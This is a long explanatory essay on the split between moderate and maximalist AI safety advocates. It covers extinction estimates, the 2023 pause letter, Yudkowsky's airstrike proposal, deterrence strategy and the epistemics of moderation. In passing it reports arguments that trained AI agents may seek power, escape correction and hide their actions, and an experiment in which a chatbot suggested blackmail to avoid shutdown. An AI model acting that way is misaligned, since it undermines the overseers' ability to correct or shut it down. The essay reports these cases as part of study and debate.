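# How moderate AI safety advocates separated themselves from extreme calls to stop AI

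## Who the moderates and the maximalists are

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Many of its researchers and campaigners think a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about how to say so in public and what to demand. Some want an international treaty banning large AI training runs, with chip monitoring and enforcement against violators. Others work for smaller measures that a company or legislature might accept now. Since 2023, people who prefer the smaller measures have repeatedly distanced themselves from the larger demands by criticising them, declining to endorse a book or campaign, or withholding money.

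The labels in this debate are loose. "Moderate" usually means an advocate who takes the risk seriously and works for limited measures that are achievable now. "Radical" means an advocate of costly restrictions such as a ban, and many participants call themselves or each other radical. "Maximalist" fits statements better than people. It describes a claim that extinction is nearly certain, or a demand for a complete and enforced halt.

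### Why some researchers expect extinction

The worry is about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), summarised the argument in September 2026 in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). Companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. An agent trained this way may end up pursuing a goal that merely accompanied high scores in training. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve if the agent holds power and resources, escapes correction and hides what it has done. Christiano takes recent incidents as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical.

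The rest of the argument is that AI could improve very quickly once it can do all the work of AI research, because each improvement would yield more and better automated researchers, which would then produce the next one. Christiano calls the evidence on the strength of this loop very uncertain, but he thinks it might bring more algorithmic progress within six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would produce superintelligence. He expects humans to lose control of it permanently unless alignment gets much better, and wrote that "if that happens then most people could die."

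If people lost control of an AI system, it could cause mass death without malice. A system far more capable than people, with aims that did not take them into account, would use land, energy and materials for those aims, and it would have reason to disable anyone able to switch it off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "doom" can also cover disasters that people cause with AI's help, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen. Almost nobody in this dispute is talking about the AI systems now on sale. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could kill all humans but said the risk does not come from present models.

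Researchers often reduce all this to one number, p(doom), which is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a total halt, put it at 99% in a profile by TIME (2023). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, with Shlegeris and Greenblatt, that he gives about 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI and 50% when he includes other catastrophes, such as an authoritarian seizure of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has said 10 to 20%, and Hubinger says over 10% within a decade. Christiano's figures are 4% over the next year and 15% over the next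 three. A list of estimates kept by PauseAI, a protest group, includes near the bottom a median of 5 to 10% among machine learning researchers and 3% among the domain experts in one forecasting study.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Some cover a year and others all future time. Some count only extinction, while Greenblatt's larger figure includes tyrannies that people could survive. Christiano says his figures convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is and are not the output of a model. Different definitions may therefore explain part of the gap between Hubinger's 10% and Greenblatt's 35%. They cannot explain the gap between either figure and 99%, which depends on whether one thinks anybody will solve alignment or stop AI development in time.

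### The organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In the late 1990s he had wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but he grew worried about its dangers. In 2001 he published a first attempt to work out how to design a benevolent one. In 2022 he announced that he no longer expected success, and he turned to persuading people not to build superhuman AI. MIRI, which Nate Soares leads, now advocates an international ban.

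PauseAI organises protests and lobbying for a halt. Holly Elmore, founder of its American sister organisation, PauseAI US, called in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* for an indefinite, global pause on developing AI more advanced than what exists. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns against superintelligence through popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

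The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is a think tank best known for its open letters. The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, does research and advocacy and works to bring more people into the field. Redwood Research works on technical safeguards that AI companies could adopt, including ways to limit the damage an AI could do even if it were working against its developers.

Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, whose employer receives its grants, reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that it has directed more than $530 million to AI risk since making the subject an official focus in 2016. Justen also describes a long and sometimes bitter disagreement between Open Philanthropy's circle and Yudkowsky's, especially over Anthropic. People around Open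 Philanthropy tend to think it is useful to have a cautious company at the frontier, while those around Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as one more company building the technology that will kill everyone.

Another group is the safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They study how models misbehave, design tests and safeguards, and argue for caution within their companies. Some of them think the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is high.

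### Four things "moderate" can mean

People easily switch between using "moderate" for a strategy and for a set of beliefs. In August 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defended moderates in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), where he used the word for a strategy. Moderates, in his sense, look for measures that would be easy for AI companies to take and try to get slightly more resources for them, while radicals seek burdensome restrictions. Yudkowsky replied beneath the post by attacking moderate beliefs. He wrote that people at Open Philanthropy had settled on comfortable views, such as a 5% risk estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, because those views made them sound reasonable. Another commenter pointed out that holding moderate beliefs is different from adopting a moderate strategy.

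Even that division is too coarse, because a person can be moderate in the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, the policy they ask for, their tactics, or their tone, without being moderate in the others.

The clearest mismatch is between people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe and the policies they support. Greenblatt thinks catastrophe is about as likely as not, and he works on cheap safeguards inside companies. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, wants everyone to stop, yet an earlier version of PauseAI's list implies a p(doom) of about 40% for him, which lies between Greenblatt's two figures. According to a note beside his entry, the other 60% consists largely of the hope that "we can pause". An estimate of doom therefore includes a guess about whether campaigns like PauseAI's will work, which is one more reason not to infer a person's politics from it. PauseAI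 tells visitors that they probably have reason to join whatever their p(doom) is.

Shlegeris attributes some of his difference from the radicals to specialisation. He is excited about many radical projects and can imagine working on them. He attributes most of the rest to real disagreement about the risks and about which interventions would help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more hesitant in *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He thought that a pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms, would be bad. He had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular policy, and he worried that people might mistake his silence for opposition to measures he would welcome.

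A very high estimate does not place someone at the end of the scale either. In the same reply to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky mocked the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for claiming 99.9999% based on what Yudkowsky considers a fallacious proof that alignment is impossible.

Advocates' tactics are usually divided into public pressure and the "inside game", which means seeking change through jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with part of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, where advocates in regulatory bodies pushed for transparency and adversarial testing requirements. It also lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading companies to test models, as results of the inside game. But the Trump administration rescinded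 the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

The most modest version of the inside game assumes almost no power. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined ten worried employees at a careless company, with perhaps 3% of its computing power and no authority to inconvenience anyone. Their safeguards would have to use few resources and be barely noticeable to colleagues, since the company would reverse anything that slowed other people's work. He thought such a group could still reduce the risk substantially. A commenter drawing on experience at Google objected that almost no useful safeguard leaves everyone else's work unaffected, and guessed that the ten would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power.

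People can work inside an AI organization and still demand large changes. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 while calling for domestic and international coordination to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. PauseAI seeks one of the most sweeping measures proposed, but it forbids its members from doing anything illegal.

Tone is the easiest of the four to observe and probably the least informative. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger, who still worked there, backed Coxon with the words "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger's tone is that of a maximalist, but he gives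 a figure far below Yudkowsky's and has chosen to work inside an AI company. Soares, whose beliefs and demands are both at the far end, recommends composure. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares) advises people to state the danger as an obvious and serious threat, without shame, because listeners pick up on embarrassment. Tone is also hard to judge. Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Christiano had softened his board statement to suit his new position, while another found it stark compared with what he used to write.

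### Two statements from 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

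The request was narrow and temporary, though it would have halted the main work of the leading companies. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the institute suggested using a limit on a training run's computing power to define "more powerful than GPT-4", and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Its staff had written the letter after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories did not help draft it, and the institute conceded that not all of them fully agreed with the text.

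The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected companies to stop. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubted that anyone could implement a worldwide pause but signed on the first day because he thought the letter would raise awareness, Murray reported for the university. Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence that someone expected a pause, and only fair evidence that they wanted the one it proposed.

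The Center for AI Safety took a different approach in its *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date for extinction and proposes no policy. The center kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted those who shared the concern to know how many others did. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without being dismissed as absurd.

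The one-sentence statement asked nothing specific of anyone, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had done so. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, whose companies were building the systems in question. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023). The statement showed that concern about extinction was respectable among experts, but not which signatories would accept a ban, a licence requirement or any restriction at all.

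### Later episodes

- March 2023: a week after the pause letter, Yudkowsky argues in TIME that six months is too little, and calls for a total halt backed by airstrikes on data centers that violate an international agreement.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares tells public radio that time is running out, in a report on the site of KPBS (2025).
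- Autumn 2025: the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Activists go on hunger strike outside AI companies. OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a member of the protest group Stop AI, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemn violence.
- By June 2026: someone has thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, an attack that Qureshi mentions in introducing an interview on populist anger about AI.
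- September 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he hopes the industry slows down, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his warning draws more than 110 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligence.

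## The 2023 TIME article and how other advocates responded

Yudkowsky refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. On 29 March 2023, he set out what he wanted instead in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Most of the argument that followed was about two sentences in the article, one on airstrikes and the other on nuclear war.

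### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky based his demands on the premise that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He thought survival was possible in principle but would take careful preparation and new scientific insights. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers would have to succeed on the first critical attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

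He therefore called for:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries
- the shutdown of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which governments would lower over the years
- tracking of every GPU sold, and immediate agreements between countries so that the banned work could not move abroad
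- willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster
- an open declaration that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve, because if researchers learn to train the same system with half the computing power, a fixed limit lets them train a better one than before. Yudkowsky would have considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it was not trained on text from the internet or to the point where it could talk or plan. He said he would drop this exception if it complicated matters. He also wanted the United States to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, since he believed the technology would kill people in both countries.

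The airstrike proposal also follows from the premise. If one cluster anywhere can kill everyone, a ban that covers only willing countries does not protect even those countries. Yudkowsky later wrote that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would not be viable. He did not expect governments to adopt his own plan either, and he expected everyone to die. He called the plan a last resort that he had spent twenty years trying to avoid.

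### Nuclear weapons and private violence

Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop their research. It also predicted that either the United States or China would treat an airstrike on its data centers as the start of a war, and dismissed the danger he was trying to prevent as a fantasy.

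Yudkowsky replied on Twitter on 31 March, and a copy of the TIME article on LessWrong now includes his reply. He said he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. If such a country was building a data center that might kill everyone, he wrote, the allies should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He explained that the nuclear risk he had mentioned in the article was the risk that the other side would retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

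He also explained why he had wanted to say something so inflammatory. Suppose Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a large training run might annihilate them, and Russia started one. The three might decide to attack even if Russia was certain to retaliate, and Russia might wrongly expect them to back down. He argued that the allies would be much safer if they had announced in advance exactly what would make them attack, and he blamed a lack of such clarity for the start of both world wars. The argument holds even if the training run isn't dangerous, as long as the allies believe it is.

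Yudkowsky thought his meaning was obvious to any reader who had not already been misled. The wording supports his interpretation but is less clear than he claimed. The sentence that mentions "some risk of nuclear exchange" also ranks preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and it does not specify who would fire first. VICE quoted the whole sentence and still misread it. A LessWrong user who shared the clarification thought that some readers there had probably made the same mistake on their own.

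Yudkowsky was also accused of encouraging individuals to attack AI researchers, an accusation that predated the article. In February 2023 he complained of a campaign to spread a false story that people working on alignment advocated violence. When critics objected that he supported coercive laws, he replied that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force. He already favoured an international ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and he accepted that police or even soldiers might have to shut down laboratories that broke the ban. He said then that he would also back a treaty against large training runs.

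Some critics made accusations that applied to anyone who feared extinction, violent or not. The writer Mike Solana argued both that AI safety advocates would get someone killed and that they could not believe their own warnings, since believers would already be killing people. The second claim assumes that killing people would help. Yudkowsky argues that it would not, because the danger ends only when all large training runs end, which no individual can bring about. The title of his April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, states this view.

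The suspicion has continued despite the clarifications. Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, later discussed the rogue data center line with a guest who worried about where such talk might lead. The guest agreed that it made no sense to blame Shapira for crimes that other people committed and that he disavowed.

### Whether it was a "call for violence"

Yudkowsky's defence on this point starts from the claim that every law rests on force, which most people accept when they think about it. If someone breaks a law and resists arrest, the police will eventually use weapons. Yet people do not usually describe a campaign for a new tax or building code as a call for violence. A treaty is a kind of law between states, so someone who asks for one, and admits that it may take airstrikes to enforce, is not calling for violence in the ordinary sense.

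Yudkowsky presented his frankness as a duty. George Orwell had warned that governments hide mass killing behind vague phrases, and Yudkowsky thought that anyone proposing a law should state the harm it would do, so that others could argue that the harm was not justified. He also thought that threatening force, even if it never had to be used, was not very different morally from using it. But he insisted that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He dislikes the restrictive zoning laws in many American cities, and admits that they too rest on force, but he does not think anyone should shoot a city councillor over them.

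One LessWrong commenter objected that legal force is still violence. A police officer who shoots someone dead may be acting legally, and perhaps rightly, but the commenter would still call the shooting violent. The commenter, who is German, added that legality had not guaranteed decency in Germany's history. This is a reasonable objection to the wording, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, since he had said openly that people might die. The same commenter sympathised with him for speaking bluntly and thought that anyone who wanted an effective treaty had to accept violent enforcement if diplomacy failed.

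There is also a practical reason to distinguish state enforcement from private violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that people who describe all state enforcement as violence can no longer condemn private attacks in particular. The researcher Stefan Schubert mocked the confusion by imagining someone who condemns terrorism against AI laboratories and is told that he must therefore oppose all ambitious regulation.

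The argument is weakest where it moves from laws to treaties. A domestic law binds everyone in its territory, but a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, and Yudkowsky had proposed attacking countries that had not signed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that studies how to do the most good, pointed out that this went well beyond what supporters were calling a "treaty with teeth". A LessWrong commenter wrote that countries rarely start wars even over violations of arms treaties, and that such a strike would be an almost unprecedented breach of sovereignty.

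Yudkowsky conceded most of this, agreeing that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor as a precedent. Others added Israel's 2007 destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria, which did not lead to war either. But in both cases, as another commenter noticed, a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so neither is much of a guide to an attack on Russia or China. Osirak is also an odd example of lawful force, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter.

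His defenders' comparison to biological weapons was better. If a country stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built the weapons, other countries would probably not feel obliged to tolerate it. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and a small state might give in long before anyone sent aircraft. Mowshowitz likewise thought that countries could enforce limits on training runs and would be unlikely to have to bomb anything. This makes the proposal less strange, but a preventive attack on a non-signatory would still not be law enforcement.

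Yudkowsky had asked governments to agree to a treaty and to commit in advance to a preventive attack, if necessary on a nuclear power that had not joined the treaty. Calling this only a request for a treaty would be misleading, but he was right that he had not called for violence as most people use the phrase, which suggests mobs or assassins.

### Whether the risk of war was worth taking

Many people who accepted Yudkowsky's clarifications still thought he was wrong about how much risk was worth taking to stop AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who was frightened of advanced AI, but put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane". The commenter thought that repeatedly bombing Chinese data centers would be suicidal, particularly since China's leaders regarded AI as a central goal and most people could not see the danger. Others found it odd that it should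 matter so much whether the chance of doom was 10% or 90%. One of them argued that a 10% chance of extinction this century is already greater than the chance of extinction from nuclear war, and that governments have long kept strikes on nuclear facilities among their options for much smaller threats.

Both sides were using the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at some point, but a decision to bomb a data center depends on how much danger comes from that particular one. One LessWrong commenter gave more than 10% for an AI catastrophe this century but less than 1% for one caused by any individual system trained in the next five years. If destroying a cluster removes a 1% chance of extinction and creates a 20% chance of a full nuclear exchange, the attack is worthwhile only if extinction is more than twenty times as bad as nuclear war. If the cluster carries a 50% chance of extinction,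 the attack is worthwhile even if the two are equally bad. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his near-certainty, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous overall can consistently reject that conclusion.

The calculation leaves out important possibilities. A credible threat might prevent the cluster from being built, so that nobody has to attack, or a country might rebuild after the strike. Another LessWrong commenter complained that people were discussing nuclear war as though it reset the danger from AI to zero. The survivors would still have to decide what to do about AI, probably with less ability to cooperate. If a dispute over alignment had caused the war, they might hate the word "alignment" even more than people now hate "eugenics".

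A commenter who worked in global health wondered which superpower Yudkowsky would trust to identify rogue data centers, and feared that rich countries would use the danger of extinction as a pretext to pursue their own interests. Countries that already had the benefits of AI might keep poorer ones from catching up. Yudkowsky had demanded a ban with no exceptions for the powerful, which would address part of this worry if carried out as written.

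### How people who shared his concern reacted

Mowshowitz gave one of the fullest defences. He shared most of Yudkowsky's worries, though not his confidence, and thought there was a substantial chance of extinction. He wrote that for anyone who held Yudkowsky's beliefs about the physical world, this was "the only known sane proposal there is to be made". Given his own beliefs, he supported working to slow or stop very large training runs and putting global limits on their size, but did not think this was the only way people might survive.

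Mowshowitz would have made the same central request for an international ban but left out the two widely quoted sentences, even if that made the article less explicit. He was unsure whether Yudkowsky had been wrong to include them, because nobody could tell how much of the attention came from Yudkowsky's bluntness. He was more critical of what happened afterwards on Twitter, where opponents asked Yudkowsky one gruesome hypothetical question after another and Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer honestly. Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were incorrect and unwise to give.

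Mowshowitz distanced himself only mildly from the article. He accepted its demand and most of its reasoning, but disagreed with its degree of certainty and its presentation. He also criticised people who used the article to discredit anyone associated with Yudkowsky, and urged readers to oppose this whatever they thought of the risk.

People on the Effective Altruism Forum worried about being associated with him. The commenter from global health, who did not follow AI safety closely, wondered whether the two sentences were "representative of AI safety folks". This commenter had heard of outsiders who thought the article read like the work of a terrorist organisation, and did not see how discussing nuclear escalation helped enough to justify the damage. Another user feared that the article would not work and would damage the field's credibility with people who cared about alignment but also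 wanted to use AI to improve the world.

A few people tried to find out how ordinary readers responded. One commenter sent the article to four friends who neither worked on AI nor had any connection to effective altruism. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted that experts took the possibility seriously and favoured slowing development drastically. The second also wanted safeguards, but found the article overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. Another user objected to showing the article to outsiders because it might put them off effective altruism. Someone replied that TIME had 1.6 million print readers and that the article did not mention the movement. The commenter who sent it to friends acknowledged that their reactions prove very little, but the committed advocates who predicted that the article would alienate people were mostly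 guessing too.

The article also reached people whom advocates had rarely reached. A reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky's sympathisers compared the official response to a scene from *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which the authorities fail to take an approaching comet seriously. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos began following Yudkowsky on Twitter. The user who had predicted a loss of credibility became less sure, and thought the attention might bring far more investment in alignment research. None of these reactions was a policy, and in later years opponents of AI bills quoted the airstrike line for their own purposes.

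A critic on LessWrong wrote that Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed proposal with AI policy experts before publishing an emotional appeal with "vague references to air strikes and nuclear conflict", so that readers could look up how the agreement would work. The critic found the proposal too vague even to judge whether it was likely to cause a nuclear war. The critic also thought it scandalous to be absolutely certain that advanced AI would kill everyone, because there was no tested theory of AI comparable to what scientists know about smallpox.

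An opponent in that discussion replied that one can be sure an activity is reckless without a complete theory. For example, someone juggling vials of smallpox in a crowded square is more dangerous than someone studying it in a secure laboratory. The opponent also thought that critics exaggerated how readily a single strike would lead to nuclear war, since Russia had made many threats over help for Ukraine without acting on them. This answers part of the complaint about certainty but not the complaint about vagueness. The article doesn't explain how governments would reach the agreement, detect a hidden cluster or decide that one was large enough to attack.

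### The same strikes, described as deterrence

Two years later, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety discussed attacks on data centers in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). His co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, were hard to dismiss as outsiders. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats advanced AI as a national security problem that could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. It describes a standoff like the one between nuclear powers, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centers if those fail.

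Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea against critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that states have both the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. The hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, out of reach of conventional weapons, and most laboratories have poor security. They thought governments would have little trouble justifying sabotage at home or abroad once a rival was close to gaining an exclusive military advantage from superintelligence.

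The physical attack is the same one Yudkowsky had described, and it carries the same risk that a nuclear power will retaliate. By his own test of lawful force, the deterrence proposal has a weaker claim to being lawful. He wanted a coalition to act under a published agreement that also bound its own members, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe rivals who act for self-preservation, without needing a treaty. Yet critics of the deterrence paper mostly treated it as strategy, arguing about whether such a standoff would be stable or whether states could see enough of each other's projects to know when to act.

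In 2025, LessWrong users discussing the paper offered several explanations. One thought that Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike broadly resembled the paper's "escalation ladder", a planned series of responses from mild to severe, but that he had mentioned only the top of the ladder. In this user's view, Yudkowsky had not explained how countries would reach an agreement, track the chips, detect cheating, or cope with improving algorithms beyond lowering the ceiling on computing power, and he had said almost nothing about the benefits of AI that people would have to give up. A neutral official could see from the paper that its authors understood how much work would be involved. The user also thought Yudkowsky had asked readers to accept his abstract argument that AI would cause extinction, when most officials lack the time or inclination to assess such arguments and rely on concrete evidence or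 expert opinion.

Other differences between the two texts would also have helped Hendrycks. He and his colleagues could present sabotage as something states would do anyway, while Yudkowsky urged states to be willing to do it. Readers who did not expect extinction could still worry about a rival gaining military supremacy. The paper did not ask the United States to give up AI, and by 2025 officials had been hearing for two years that AI was important to national security. Hendrycks's co-authors also included a former head of Google and a prominent AI executive. With so many differences at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered most, but it makes it hard to believe that mentioning force was enough by itself to exclude a proposal from respectable discussion.

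### Force as a gaffe

People working on AI policy seem to have drawn that conclusion anyway. In the same 2025 exchange, one participant described a community so anxious to avoid embarrassing mistakes that its members hardly ever mentioned military responses. The participant said many would admit, if pressed, that force was appropriate in some AI scenarios, but they kept quiet because colleagues would consider anyone who brought it up politically irresponsible.

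Another participant, who knew the Washington policy world from the inside, found this puzzling because the blunder there would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out ever using the military against it. The first participant replied that people had mocked Yudkowsky. Some had privately tried to persuade this participant that Yudkowsky's mention of military escalation was "one of the worst things that anyone has ever done for AI policy", citing mostly Twitter threads in which opponents made fun of it.

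This is one person's account of conversations with unnamed people, so it cannot establish how common the opinion was. Those people also offered poor evidence. Opponents' mockery shows that they found the line useful, but they might have found another if he had left it out, and their mockery reveals little about officials who never joined in. The participant accepted that the damage was partly real and thought the policy community had misunderstood how such controversies work.

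The user who had listed the gaps in Yudkowsky's article no longer thought it had done lasting harm. At the time, the user and others had worried that it would make AI safety as a whole look bad. By 2025, concern about AI was common enough, and shared by enough people with their own reputations, that PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks could each take their own approach and tell anyone who asked that they were not like the others.

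## The case for moderation and public distance

Moderates have better reasons than fear of embarrassment for keeping away from other advocates. Some believe their way of working keeps their thinking accurate. Others fear that a popular movement would make officials lose trust in experts. People who think disaster is possible but unlikely have a simpler reason, which is that they disagree with claims that extinction is nearly certain.

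### Accuracy

Shlegeris wrote *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* in response to the common complaint that people who deal with AI companies lose their judgement. He agreed that they tend to become too friendly with the companies, but thought critics overlooked whom moderates have to persuade. He spends much of his time arguing with company staff who understand AI and know how their own employer works. They notice when he bluffs and think less of him for it, and they attack any weak step in his arguments, so he has to look for better evidence. He can add every qualification he believes in without losing his audience, and he expects these conversations to change his mind.

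Moderates also make specific requests, so they find out whether anyone acts on them. Radicals rarely get such a test. Shlegeris thought people who only pretend to agree with radicals could therefore deceive them more easily, though he admitted that moderates had been fooled too. Most of a radical's listeners know little about AI and pay attention only briefly, and Shlegeris thought many radicals had become sloppy as a result and repeated their side's slogans. He found it strange that LessWrong users, who are usually alert to how activism affects people's thinking, had worried so little about this when they became activists themselves.

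People who make videos about AI risk describe the same pressure. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video on an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then drew 10 million views. The murder detail came from Anthropic's own paper, but viewers responded to the most frightening detail available, and few could judge how much weight it deserved. In *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, an advocate of popular organising argues that correcting people's concerns about data centers does AI safety more harm than good, because listeners feel that experts are calling them stupid. The advocate still wants to correct misconceptions, but more tactfully. People arguing with engineers seldom have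 to choose between correcting a mistake and keeping the listener's goodwill.

Shlegeris did not think any of this was a strong reason to believe moderates have the right strategy. He also noted that he works outside the AI companies, and that taking a job inside one poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. He later said that he had written the post in about twenty minutes and had no settled opinion on the overall question.

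Yudkowsky replied that moderates had a bad record. His main example was "bio anchors", a forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and her median date for its arrival was about 2050. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who followed the evidence instead of the moderates' comfortable consensus would end up looking like an extremist. This is a more serious charge than making a bad forecast, because it implies that moderates chose their conclusion in advance because they wanted to seem moderate.

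Yudkowsky wrote incorrectly that Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A commenter replied that the 80% was the chance of *strong incentives* to build a much more narrowly defined system, one that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain from power over people. Yudkowsky accepted the correction, and the commenter agreed with him that Carlsmith's method was flawed. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps leading to disaster, which gives too low a result if disaster can also happen when one of the steps fails.

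The bio anchors forecast was also less confident than "2050" suggests, since it gave roughly a 25% chance of such an AI by 2040. One commenter read Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks as implying a median between 2040 and 2045. Another thought the gap between a 25% and a 50% chance by 2040 was far too small for one forecast to be crazy and the other sensible. That commenter later withdrew the comment and admitted to being cross.

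Users then argued about whether anyone could have known better at the time. One wrote that calling a mistake obvious afterwards adds no evidence, and that only predictions made in advance should count. Another compared the forecasts to a published proof that mathematicians accept until somebody finds a counterexample. In that case the error was in the reasoning from the start, and the mathematicians should ask why they missed it. The comparison fairly describes what Yudkowsky was trying to do, but he would still have to show that a desire to sound moderate caused the error, and two reports are not enough evidence.

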